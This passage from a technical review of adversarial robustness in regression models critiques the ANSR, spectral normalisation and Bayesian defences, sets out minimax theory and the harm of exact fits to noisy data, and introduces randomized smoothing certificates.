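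The estimate can also be wrong. If two neighbours happen to share the same true value, the allowance is zero and any change in the model's output is penalised. If noise drives their true values apart, the allowance is too large. The penalty also jumps at the threshold, because it is the square of the whole change rather than of the excess. With an allowance of 2, the penalty is zero for a change of 1.9 and 4.41 for a change of 2.1.

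### Gradient regularisation and the pseudo-Huber loss

Nguyen and Raff compared ANSR with two other defences, each chosen to represent a rival account of why ANSR might work.

Gradient regularisation penalises the model's sensitivity to its input, even where the output should change. It is derived from a first-order approximation to training against the worst perturbation, and it adds ε times the dual norm of the gradient to the loss. If ANSR worked only by making the model less sensitive, gradient regularisation should do at least as well.

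However, the version they tested penalises the gradient of the loss and not that of the model. With squared error, the objective is

r² + 2σ|r| ‖∇f(x)‖₁

where r is the residual and σ is the penalty's strength. For a linear model, the exact worst-case error is r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁². Gradient regularisation reproduces the middle term and omits the last one, so its penalty fades as the fit improves. In the two-sensor example, both models fit perfectly and have no residual, so both have a penalty of zero, and the method can't tell (0.5, 0.5) from (51, −50). Nguyen and Raff describe gradient regularisation as penalising the absolute condition number, but this version does so only in proportion to the model's existing error. That makes it a weaker rival than the description suggests, especially on tasks where the attack matters more than the original error.

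The pseudo-Huber loss has no penalty on sensitivity. It replaces squared error with

s²(√(1 + (r/s)²) − 1)

which behaves like r²/2 for small residuals and like s|r| for large ones. With s = 1, a residual of 10 costs about 9, where half the squared error would be 50. Outliers therefore pull less on the model. The rival account here is that networks become vulnerable by bending themselves to fit unusual records, so that a loss that tolerates outliers would produce a simpler and safer function.

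### Results on six tasks

The six tasks come from five public datasets. The networks predicted house prices in Boston, in thousands of dollars (506 records and 13 inputs), the number of murders in US communities (2,215 records and 101 inputs), the position of a CT scan slice along the body (53,500 records and 384 inputs), a risk score for software (107,856 records and 482 inputs), and the wear on the frigate's compressor and, as a separate task, on its turbine (11,934 records and 16 inputs). Each network had one hidden layer, with as many units as the task had inputs. Nguyen and Raff trained each network six times and attacked it with FGSM and PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They tuned every defence to minimise the error under PGD.

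The table gives the average mean squared error.

| Task | No attack, undefended | No attack, ANSR | PGD, undefended | PGD, pseudo-Huber | PGD, gradient reg. | PGD, ANSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Crime | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 354 | 1,910 | 287 |
| CT slices | 94 | 145 | 522 | 545 | 376 | 321 |
| Malware | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.287 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
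| Compressor | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Turbine | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0154 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 |

ANSR has the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks, but some of the results are much more meaningful than others.

The defence worked best on the Boston housing data, where it cut the error under PGD by almost half, from 48.9 to 25.0, and barely changed accuracy on unaltered records. The attack raised RMSE by about $3,200 for the undefended network and about $1,200 for the defended one.

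The mean squared error under attack fell much further on the crime data, from 2,010 to 287, but nearly all of the reduction came from a better fit to unaltered data, where the error fell from 1,840 to 252. The attack raised the undefended network's RMSE by only 1.9 murders, from 42.9 to 44.8, and the defended network's by 1.1. The pseudo-Huber loss also reduced the clean error to 295, so the undefended network's main problem was probably a handful of large cities, whose murder counts run into the hundreds.

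On the CT slices, ANSR cut the RMSE under attack from 22.8 to 17.9 but raised it on unaltered scans from 9.7 to 12.0. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen.

The malware scores lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. Under attack, the ANSR network did no better than that. Only gradient regularisation clearly did better, with an error of 0.157, and it used a penalty 29 times as strong as its derivation recommends. PGD did less damage to this network than single-step FGSM (0.157 against 0.169), which happened nowhere else in the experiments on individual defences. PGD takes ten steps within the same budget, so it should do at least as much damage. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, but it may mean that the heavy penalty made the gradients less useful to the attack, and that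 the network is less robust than it looks.

The gain on the turbine task, from 0.0132 to 0.0127, is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The compressor result is more convincing statistically. A more serious problem with both tasks is that, even before any attack, every network in the study was less accurate than always guessing the midpoint of the range. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014), the compressor values run only from 0.95 to 1 and the turbine values from 0.975 to 1, in equal steps of 0.001, so guessing the midpoint gives a mean squared error of about 0.00022 for the compressor and 0.00006 for the turbine.

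Under attack, the typical compressor error with ANSR was 0.11, more than twice the width of the whole range, which runs from 0.95 to 1. Clipping predictions to that range would keep the squared error below 0.0025 under any attack, almost five times better than ANSR. For the turbine, clipping would beat ANSR by a factor of twenty. These two tasks therefore show how far an attack can push a poor model, but they provide little evidence about how to defend a good one.

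ANSR's allowance may also work badly on this dataset. Its 11,934 records are every combination of 51 compressor values, 26 turbine values and 9 ship speeds. If a record's nearest neighbour differs only in its turbine value, the two compressor values are identical, so ANSR penalises any change in the compressor prediction.

Combining all three defences gave the lowest error under PGD on the CT slices (270) and the turbine (0.0119). On malware, the error under PGD was 0.194, but the combination nearly tripled the error on unaltered software, from 0.067 to 0.181. Nguyen and Raff take the improvements as further evidence that ANSR does something the other two defences don't. The CT result supports that, but the turbine result is again within the variation between runs.

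### How well the rival explanations were tested

Nguyen and Raff reject the outlier account because the pseudo-Huber loss and ANSR behaved too differently. The two gave similar results on the crime and malware data, but the pseudo-Huber loss reduced the error under attack by only a tenth on Boston housing and slightly increased it on the CT slices. Their argument is reasonable, though it leaves outliers as part of the explanation for the crime data.

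Nguyen and Raff also conclude that a regression model needs some unpenalised sensitivity, because ANSR, which allows it, beat gradient regularisation on five tasks. The comparison can't establish this, since the methods differ in other ways too. Unlike gradient regularisation, ANSR also samples random points, adapts its radius to the data and keeps its penalty when the residual is zero. Running ANSR without the allowance would have isolated its effect, but they don't report that experiment.

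Two further explanations concern where attacks succeed. One is that errors under attack grow with the true value. There was some sign of this overall, but on the CT slices all the defended networks were unusually vulnerable near a position of 27, and on the crime data the errors of the ANSR and pseudo-Huber networks did not depend on the true value. The other explanation is that attacks succeed where training examples are too sparse to constrain the network's predictions well. Nguyen and Raff plotted the error under attack against each record's distance from its nearest neighbour and found no consistent relationship. On the naval data, the most damaging attacks were all in dense regions.

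That second test doesn't rule out the mechanism in the two-sensor example. Every record there may have a close neighbour, yet the data still don't constrain the model's predictions when the sensors disagree. The mechanism depends on the direction in which data are missing, which distance to the nearest neighbour doesn't measure.

The measure behind these plots is also weak. What Nguyen and Raff call the magnitude of the perturbation is the distance between the attacked prediction and the true value, which includes the error the model made before the attack. They report that ANSR moved most of this distribution close to zero on every task except malware, and see this as a sign that it addresses the root of the problem. On the crime data, a better fit would have produced the same shift with no gain in robustness. The fooling error, which compares predictions before and after the attack, would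 have distinguished a better fit from a gain in robustness.

### Limits of the experiment

Ten steps of PGD is a modest attack by current standards, but that probably matters less here than elsewhere. On every task except malware, PGD raised the undefended network's error by barely 1% more than FGSM did. The networks must therefore be almost linear within the perturbation budget, and for a linear function with one output, a single step already finds the worst case. Nguyen and Raff did not test deeper networks, which can curve more sharply.

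A more basic concern is that ANSR samples random points while an attacker picks the worst one. For a linear model with d coefficients of equal size, the worst point in an ℓ∞ box moves the output √(3d) times as far as a typical random point. The ratio is 6 for the 13 inputs of the Boston data and 34 for the 384 inputs of the CT slices. A hundred samples are also very unlikely to include the worst corner of a 384-dimensional box. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their average may not cover the region where adversarial examples lie. Sampling still helps, because coefficients that make random changes harmful also make deliberate ones harmful. But it effectively controls the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients, while an ℓ∞ attacker exploits the ℓ1 norm.

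ANSR is simple and takes little compute. It needs only extra predictions at random points, while gradient regularisation has to differentiate through a gradient.

### Changing the loss or capping the layers

The later paper *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* applies the idea of stability in another form. It replaces squared error with a loss that compares predictions across groups of training examples and encourages similar inputs to receive similar outputs. It also limits how much information the network's internal representation keeps about the input, in the hope of discarding details that an attacker could exploit.

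On data about household appliances' energy use, the method's RMSE was 0.056 without an attack and 0.290 under FGSM with a budget of 0.1. Five other information-limiting methods scored between 0.385 and 0.502 under the same attack. On Californian house prices, the method was only slightly better than the next best under FGSM, at 0.635 against 0.641, and it was worse under PGD, at 0.755 against 0.732. The paper nevertheless describes its method as better under both attacks. Because it compares only information-limiting methods, and doesn't attack an ordinary network or one trained against attacks, its results can't show how much protection such methods provide in general.

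Gupta and colleagues tried a more direct approach called spectral normalisation, which bounds the network's global Lipschitz constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the largest factor by which it can stretch an ℓ2 perturbation. ReLU units don't stretch the perturbation further, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. To keep this product below a target L in a network with m layers, training holds each layer's norm below the m-th root of L. With four layers and a target of 16, each layer's limit is 2.

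Capping each layer's norm can restrict a network more than necessary, because the layers' stretches don't always compound. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, and the next layer sets the first to zero and doubles the second. The product of their norms is 4, but together they map every input to zero.

The table shows the effect on their two-step Jacobian attack, at the larger ℓ2 budget for each dataset.

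| Dataset | Fooling error, standard | Fooling error, capped | Growth SMAPE, standard | Growth SMAPE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0080 | 0.0077 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Wine | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Abalone | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Flight times | 0.0240 | 0.0175 | 1.24 | 0.72 |

Capping the layers reduced how far the wine predictions moved by a factor of seven and the abalone predictions by a factor of three. It hardly affected the power-plant network, perhaps because that network was already close to its target. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the technique makes trained models more robust.

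They don't report the capped networks' accuracy without an attack, so the networks may appear robust partly because they predict less accurately. A constant model, for example, would bring both measures to zero. On the flight data, the fooling error fell by 27%, but growth SMAPE, which depends only on the ratio between the errors before and after the attack, fell by 42%. If the clean error had stayed at 0.0092, growth SMAPE should have fallen by much less. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the clean error rose by half or more, so part of the apparent robustness on that dataset may be an ordinary loss of accuracy.

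### Bayesian defences on wine and energy data

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* compares a wider set of defences and does report clean errors. Its models are Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights and so predict a range of values with probabilities attached. The regression models each had two hidden layers of 16 units, and the two regression datasets cover wine quality and the energy efficiency of buildings.

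The comparison includes an undefended network and one with standard adversarial training, where half of each training batch consists of examples altered by a one-step attack. Two of the new defences also train on a mixture of clean and attacked examples, but vary the attacks at random. "Mixed attacks" draws on several algorithms and settings, and "learned attacks" uses a second neural network to generate the perturbations. The two purification defences do not change training. For each input, they estimate which training inputs the attacker might have started from and average the model's predictions for those. The online version also counts network weights more heavily if they would make the observed input more likely.

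The table shows RMSE under an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD used 50 steps. PGD⁺ used 25 steps to increase the error and 25 to increase the model's uncertainty.

| Defence | Wine: clean | Wine: PGD | Wine: PGD⁺ | Energy: clean | Energy: PGD | Energy: PGD⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
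| Mixed attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Learned attacks | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| Purification, online | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| Purification, offline | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 2.85 | 2.98 | 3.18 |

On the wine data, training on learned attacks nearly eliminated the damage and only slightly reduced accuracy. On the energy data, training on mixed attacks gave the lowest error under PGD, but purification did better under PGD⁺. The purified models' errors were almost the same with and without an attack, and were higher than the other models' on clean data. This would be expected if a model averages over so many training inputs that its predictions barely vary. The researchers attribute purification's lower accuracy on clean images in their classification tests to oversmoothing.

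Standard adversarial training did surprisingly badly, with an error of 6.75 on the wine data even against a one-step attack like those in its training. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, its accuracy under the one-step attack was 44%, compared with 81% for a version that only added random noise to the training attacks. The standard version was also less accurate on clean images (87% against 96%). The researchers attribute the difference to the noise, but poor tuning of the standard version could have the same effect, and the gap is large enough that this is worth checking. The results are good evidence that the new training methods work, but weaker evidence that they beat a well-tuned version of the old one.

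PGD⁺ raised the error more than PGD did on every undefended or adversarially trained network in the table, although it uses half of its steps for a different goal. Either plain PGD falls well short of the worst case on these models, or the two stages of PGD⁺ together change the input more than one budget allows. Either way, the PGD columns may understate the error an attacker could cause.

The ℓ2 budget of 2 is also large. Spread across the eleven inputs of the wine data, it lets every input change by 0.6, six times as much as Nguyen and Raff allowed, although the two studies may have scaled their inputs differently. An error of 15 on a quality scale from 0 to 10 also means the undefended network predicted impossible scores, which limiting its output to that range would have prevented.

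These defences can worsen a Bayesian model's uncertainty estimates, which RMSE does not measure. Negative log-likelihood measures how well the true values fit the model's predicted probabilities, with lower scores being better. On energy data with no attack, the network trained on learned attacks had about the same RMSE as the undefended one (2.25 against 2.32), but its uncertainty estimates were considerably worse, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.75 against 0.64. Under PGD, the defended network had a far better negative log-likelihood, 3.48 against 161.

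No study has tested ANSR, spectral normalisation and these Bayesian defences on the same networks with the same attack. Two of the comparisons use wine data, but their networks, attack budgets and error measures differ, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

### Cause or restatement

For a small budget ε, the most an attack can change a regression model's output is ε times the model's absolute condition number. Explaining an attack's success by bad conditioning is therefore nearly circular, because bad conditioning means that small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. Nguyen and Raff expect a numerically stable function to satisfy |f(x) − f(x + δ)| ≤ τ for small δ and some threshold τ. This is also the condition for an attack to fail when the tolerance is τ. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* uses the same inequality to define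 robustness for regression models.

The claim has more content for a classifier, whose decision margin matters as well, so poor conditioning is only part of the explanation there.

A real explanation would have to show why training produces a function more sensitive than the true one. The two-sensor example suggests one reason: data that never vary in some direction don't constrain how the model responds in that direction, and an attacker can exploit this by changing inputs in that direction. This account makes two testable predictions. Damaging perturbations should point mostly in directions where the training data barely vary, and removing one of two duplicate inputs should make a model more robust without affecting its accuracy. Nguyen and Raff tested neither prediction, and they settled on instability mainly because the alternatives they examined fitted the results less well. The model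 may also become too sensitive by fitting noise in the true values.

ANSR was bound to reduce damage because it reduces sensitivity, but its effect on clean error had to be measured. On Boston housing, the penalty removed much of the damage and left the clean error at 14.8, against 14.7 without it, so the undefended network's extra sensitivity did not improve its accuracy on ordinary houses. On the CT slices, however, the clean error rose by half, so either some of the sensitivity was useful or the penalty, tuned for performance under attack, was too strong.

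## How robust any regression method can be

There is a limit to how robust any defence can make a regression model, and statisticians have worked out that limit across all possible training methods. Their theorems also show that a model that fits noisy training data exactly is much easier to attack than it needs to be.

### Adversarial risk and minimax rates

The theorems assume that each recorded value is y = f*(x) + ξ, where f* is the true function and ξ is random noise that averages zero. A training method receives n such records with d inputs each and returns a model f. The model's adversarial risk is the expected value, for a new input x, of

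max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of (f(x′) − f*(x))²

This version measures the error from f* at the original input instead of from the recorded value.

The risk also depends on the true function f*. A method that always predicts 5 is perfect if f* is always 5. To rule out lucky guesses, statisticians judge a method by its worst-case risk, which is its risk on the least favourable function in a broad class. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast it shrinks as n grows, ignoring constant factors.

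The number s measures how smooth the functions in the class are. With s = 1, the slope can't exceed a fixed bound in size. With s below 1, the function can be more jagged, and a step of length ε can change it by up to a fixed multiple of ε^s. With s = 2, the slope can change only at a limited rate, and higher values of s also restrict higher derivatives.

For inputs between 0 and 1, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, proved that the minimax adversarial risk is of order

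ε^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The second term is the ordinary minimax risk, with no attacker. Local averaging shows where it comes from. To predict at x, average the recorded values within a distance h. A wide neighbourhood includes points where the true function differs, which adds a squared error of about h^(2s). A narrow one holds only about nh^d points, so noise adds about 1/(nh^d). The two errors balance at h = n^(−1/(2s + d)), where each equals the second term. (For s above 1, a local polynomial has to replace the plain average.)

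The first term is the largest amount the true function can change within the budget, squared. Suppose f*(x) = x and ε = 0.1. An attacker can move an input of 0.4 up to 0.5, or an input of 0.6 down to 0.5. The model makes the same prediction in both cases, but the correct answers are 0.4 and 0.6, so it must be off by at least 0.1 in one of them. Even someone who knew f* exactly could not avoid this error. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, had already found the same two-part structure for the largest error over all inputs.

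This floor exists only because the definition keeps the correct answer fixed when the attacker changes the input. If the correct answer changed with the input, the most an attacker could do would be to find the input where f is furthest from f*. With the best methods, that largest error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, almost as fast as the average error does.

### The critical attack size

With s = 1, d = 4 and n = 1,000,000, the second term is 1,000,000^(−1/3) = 0.01, and the best neighbourhood has a width of about 0.1 and holds about 100 training points. The first term, ε², also reaches 0.01 at ε = 0.1, so, ignoring constants, attacks begin to dominate at a budget of about a tenth of each input's range. A thousand times as much data would cut the second term to 0.001 and leave the first unchanged, so the total risk at that budget would fall only from 0.02 to 0.011.

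The critical attack size is the budget at which the two terms are equal. It changes unexpectedly with smoothness, as these values for the same n and d show.

| Smoothness s | Ordinary risk | Critical budget | Risk at a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The critical budget rises until s = 1 and then falls, because the ordinary risk of smoother functions is so small that the error from a weaker attack is enough to exceed it. Smoother functions are not more fragile, since the values in the last column keep falling.

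Peng and Yang also describe a method that achieves the best rate. It divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the training data around each cell's centre. Against weak attacks, the ordinary neighbourhood width works best. Once ε exceeds that width, the neighbourhood should be about as wide as ε. The method uses clean data and doesn't simulate attacks.

It is less clear whether adversarial training can do as well. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) found that ordinary adversarial training makes neural networks inconsistent, meaning their error does not shrink to zero however much data they receive, but that a corrected version makes the largest error shrink at the best possible rate.

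Rates also omit differences that matter in practice. They are calculated with the number of inputs, d, fixed, so ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets of the same size have the same rate, even though an ℓ∞ attacker can move a prediction further when d is large.

### The corresponding limit for classifiers

How much an attack raises a classifier's error rate depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary between classes. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's error rate under attack with the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve without an attack. The difference equals, within a factor of two, the classifier's excess error without an attack plus the probability that an attacker can change the predicted class of a random input.

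The best classifier therefore ignores some real detail. Suppose the correct class in a strip of width h differs from the class around it. Ignoring the strip lowers accuracy by about h^(s + 1), because the evidence for the strip's class can't become strong within a narrow strip. Keeping it creates new boundaries, and the attacker can exploit the inputs within ε of them, which lowers accuracy by about ε. Strips narrower than ε^(1/(s + 1)) therefore aren't worth keeping.

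With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, that width is 0.1. With plentiful data, the best regression method smooths only over a width of about 0.01. Erasing a small bump in the true function is less useful in regression, because keeping the bump can cause an error of at most the bump's height.

### Exact fits to noisy data

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, noise included. Without an attacker, this can be harmless. For example, an accurate, smooth model could have a very narrow spike at each training point, so that it passes through every recorded value. New inputs almost never land on a spike, so the spikes barely change the average error. Some exact fits achieve the ordinary minimax rate.

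*Fit without fear* (2021) compares a model that fits noisy training data exactly to raisin bread, where the raisins are small regions of wrong predictions around the noisy points. Random perturbations miss these regions, but a targeted search finds them easily. For classifiers, *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proves that an exact fit can agree with the best possible classifier on almost every input and still, with enough noisy data, disagree with it somewhere near every input.

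Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, worked out the cost for regression. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. The recorded values are then pure noise, and a model that fits them exactly returns ξᵢ at training input xᵢ. An attacker who can reach several training points picks the one with the largest noise. Whatever the model does elsewhere, its adversarial risk is at least the average over x of

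the expected maximum of ξᵢ² over all training points within ε of x

The argument's only assumption about the model is that it fits the data. For a general smooth function, the best exact fit has a risk of the same order as this term plus the two terms above.

About nε^d training points lie within reach of a typical input. When nε^d is far below one, it is roughly the probability that any training point is within reach, so the extra term is about nε^d times the noise variance. Once nε^d reaches one, the extra term is comparable to the noise variance and no longer shrinks as n grows. When many points are within reach, the extra term grows like log(nε^d), because the largest of their noise values increases with the number of points.

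The table continues the example with a million records, four inputs and s = 1. The noise is Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the figures leave out other constants.

| Budget | Training points in reach | Best possible risk | Extra risk from an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.032 | 1 | 0.011 | About 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.020 | About 8 |

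An exact fit begins to degrade at a budget of about 0.01, a tenth of the critical size for the best method. At 0.1, its risk is hundreds of times the minimum. Because the extra term keeps growing while the true function is bounded, even a model that always predicts zero eventually does better.

More data can make this worse. At a budget of 0.01, going from one million records to 100 million lowers the ordinary risk from 0.01 to 0.002. But it also puts a training point within reach of a typical input, which raises the extra risk from 0.01 to about 0.8. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. It affects only models that fit the noise, but other models can benefit from extra data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) found that image classifiers with adversarial training needed far more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without an attack.

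More inputs have the opposite effect, because they spread the training points out. With eight inputs instead of four, an attacker needs a budget of about 0.18 instead of 0.032 to reach one of a million training points. But the ordinary risk also rises, from 0.01 to 0.063.

A close fit can also cause harm, even if it isn't exact. If a model passes within a distance c of every recorded value, the attacker can still exploit any noise larger than c. When c is a fixed number of standard deviations, the damage follows the same pattern as for an exact fit. To be sure of avoiding this damage, c has to grow like √(log n), which is roughly the size of the largest noise value in the training set. For a million records, that is about five standard deviations.

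### Simulations and fuel economy

Peng and Yang tested six methods on simulated data with one input between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The table shows the median squared error relative to the true function, x³ − x, over 100 repetitions with 80 training examples.

| Method | No attack | Budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, but within 0.91 of each recorded value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
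| Same, but within 0.3 of each recorded value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest training example | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Exact-fitting neural network with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The true function is steep near the ends of its range, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.05 under this attack. More than half of the first method's increase in error was therefore probably unavoidable. Without an attack, the local polynomial with an exact fit was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, but its error under attack was five times as large. The neural network's result is harder to interpret because the network was already inaccurate before the attack.

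The sample-size effect also appeared. For the true function x + cos(3x) and a budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the ordinary local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact-fitting version's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

They also trained a neural network to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower, using 300 of 392 cars for training and repeating the split 100 times. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the median squared error on the other cars rose 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1, it rose from 1.313 to 3.042.

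This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations. The standard error of the last figure is 1.213, and longer training can make a network steeper for reasons unrelated to noise. With all seven predictors, the attack increased the error by a smaller factor, as the theory predicts for more inputs. But the added predictors also carried useful information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

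### Deep networks in practice

Peng and Yang apply their theorem to any deep network whose squared training errors add up to no more than a fixed multiple of the noise variance. For such a network, no change of architecture can restore the best rate. The condition is demanding, because with a million examples and a noise variance of 1, the average squared training error has to be around one millionth. Many networks are not trained that far, and the theorem does not cover them.

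Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that minimum-norm exact fits in linear models are vulnerable to attack even when they predict ordinary data well. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied idealised, extremely wide networks. They found that stopping training at the right time achieves the best rate, while continuing until the network overfits makes the adversarial risk grow without limit. These networks simplify how real ones learn, so the result is only suggestive for networks in use.

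The theorems on exact fits assume a smooth true function, inputs that spread over their whole range, and noise in the recorded values. A network trained to imitate a deterministic physics simulator has no noise to learn, so the extra term vanishes. If two sensors always agree, their readings don't spread over the whole range of possible pairs, so the theorems don't cover an attacker who makes them disagree.

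### Why smooth exact fits need large models

Larger networks are often more robust, even though they can more easily fit the training data exactly, which may be harmful. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) partly explain this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They prove that if a model with p parameters fits n training examples of input dimension d more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). A model with about n parameters can therefore fit the examples exactly only by being steep, and a smooth exact fit needs about nd parameters.

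Their proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits the data. Suppose the n recorded values are random +1s and −1s. If the inputs have a large number of dimensions d and follow a distribution such as a Gaussian, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of them, so the chance that it matches all n values is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². The proof requires weights of moderate size, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the two-layer case without that restriction.

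Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits, in which networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law predicts 1 to 10 million if the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions. They call this comparison highly speculative, and the experiments tested classifiers rather than regression models.

The law is compatible with the harm from exact fitting because the two results assume different spacing between training points. With enough input variables, random training points lie far apart. A large model can then place a gentle bump around each one, and an attacker limited to small changes cannot move a typical input to the top of a bump. Peng and Yang instead keep d fixed while n grows, so the points get closer together.

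Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, connect these cases by proving that fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however large the model is. Neighbouring training points are typically no more than about n^(−1/d) apart, so the model has to change quickly between them to match their different noise. For a million examples, n^(1/d) is about 32 with four inputs but only about 1.1 with 100. Extra parameters can remove steepness caused by too small a model, but not steepness caused by crowded, noisy data, and they don't guarantee a smooth fit.

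These bounds don't translate directly into adversarial risk, because a Lipschitz constant describes a model's steepest point, while the risk is an average over inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the link between the Lipschitz constant and error under attack on new data an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) has since linked the two mathematically and obtained a lower bound on steepness of the same order, n^(1/d).

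Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could make very large models unnecessary. In the fuel-economy experiment with two inputs, the median error under attack was lowest after 20 epochs, and the ordinary error after 30.

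## Guaranteed bounds on the change in a prediction

When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a damaging perturbation. A certificate removes this doubt for one prediction at a time, because it is a proven bound that covers every perturbation within a stated budget. For a classifier, a certificate of radius R guarantees that no perturbation of size R or less changes the class. For a regression model, it guarantees that the prediction moves by no more than the tolerance τ:

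|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

A Lipschitz constant K gives such a certificate directly, with R = τ/K, but the constants researchers can compute for large networks tend to be very loose. Randomized smoothing instead combines the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, and the bound applies to this combined output. It needs no access to the model's internals.

### Smoothing a classifier

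Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version for classifiers. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the certified ℓ2 radius is

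R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The winning class loses the most votes when the boundary between classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). When σ is 0.5, a perturbation of 0.3 lowers pA from 0.9 to 0.75, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where the two classes tie. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

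### Why a plain average is not enough

The simplest version of randomized smoothing for regression returns the average output over random noise e, g(x) = average of f(x + e). The proof for classifiers does not carry over, because each noisy copy of a classifier's input counts as only one vote, while a single regression output can be large enough to outweigh all the others.

Suppose a model outputs 0 everywhere except in a distant region, where it outputs 10,000. With σ = 0.5, one noisy copy in 10,000 lands in that region, so the average is 1. A perturbation of 0.25 towards the region raises that share to about 6.4 in 10,000 and the average to about 6.4. If the model output a million there, the same perturbation would raise the average from 100 to about 640. The change therefore cannot be bounded without some limit on the outputs.

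One option is to limit the output's range. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, give the formula. If outputs lie between l and u, and η = σΦ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)), then

l + (u − l) Φ((η − R)/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) Φ((η + R)/σ)

For a prediction of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with σ = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bounds are 4.2 and 5.8. For a prediction of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, they are 42 and 58. An unnecessarily wide range therefore makes the certificate weak, even if the model's outputs barely vary.

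*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead returns the median to certify object detectors. After a perturbation of size R, the median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs, Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ). When R is a fifth of σ, these are the 42nd and 58th percentiles. This bound does not require a bounded output range, and in the example with the distant region the median stays at 0. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses the same percentile bounds for models that score image quality, but adds the noise to features extracted from the image.

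### Trimmed averages and acceptance regions

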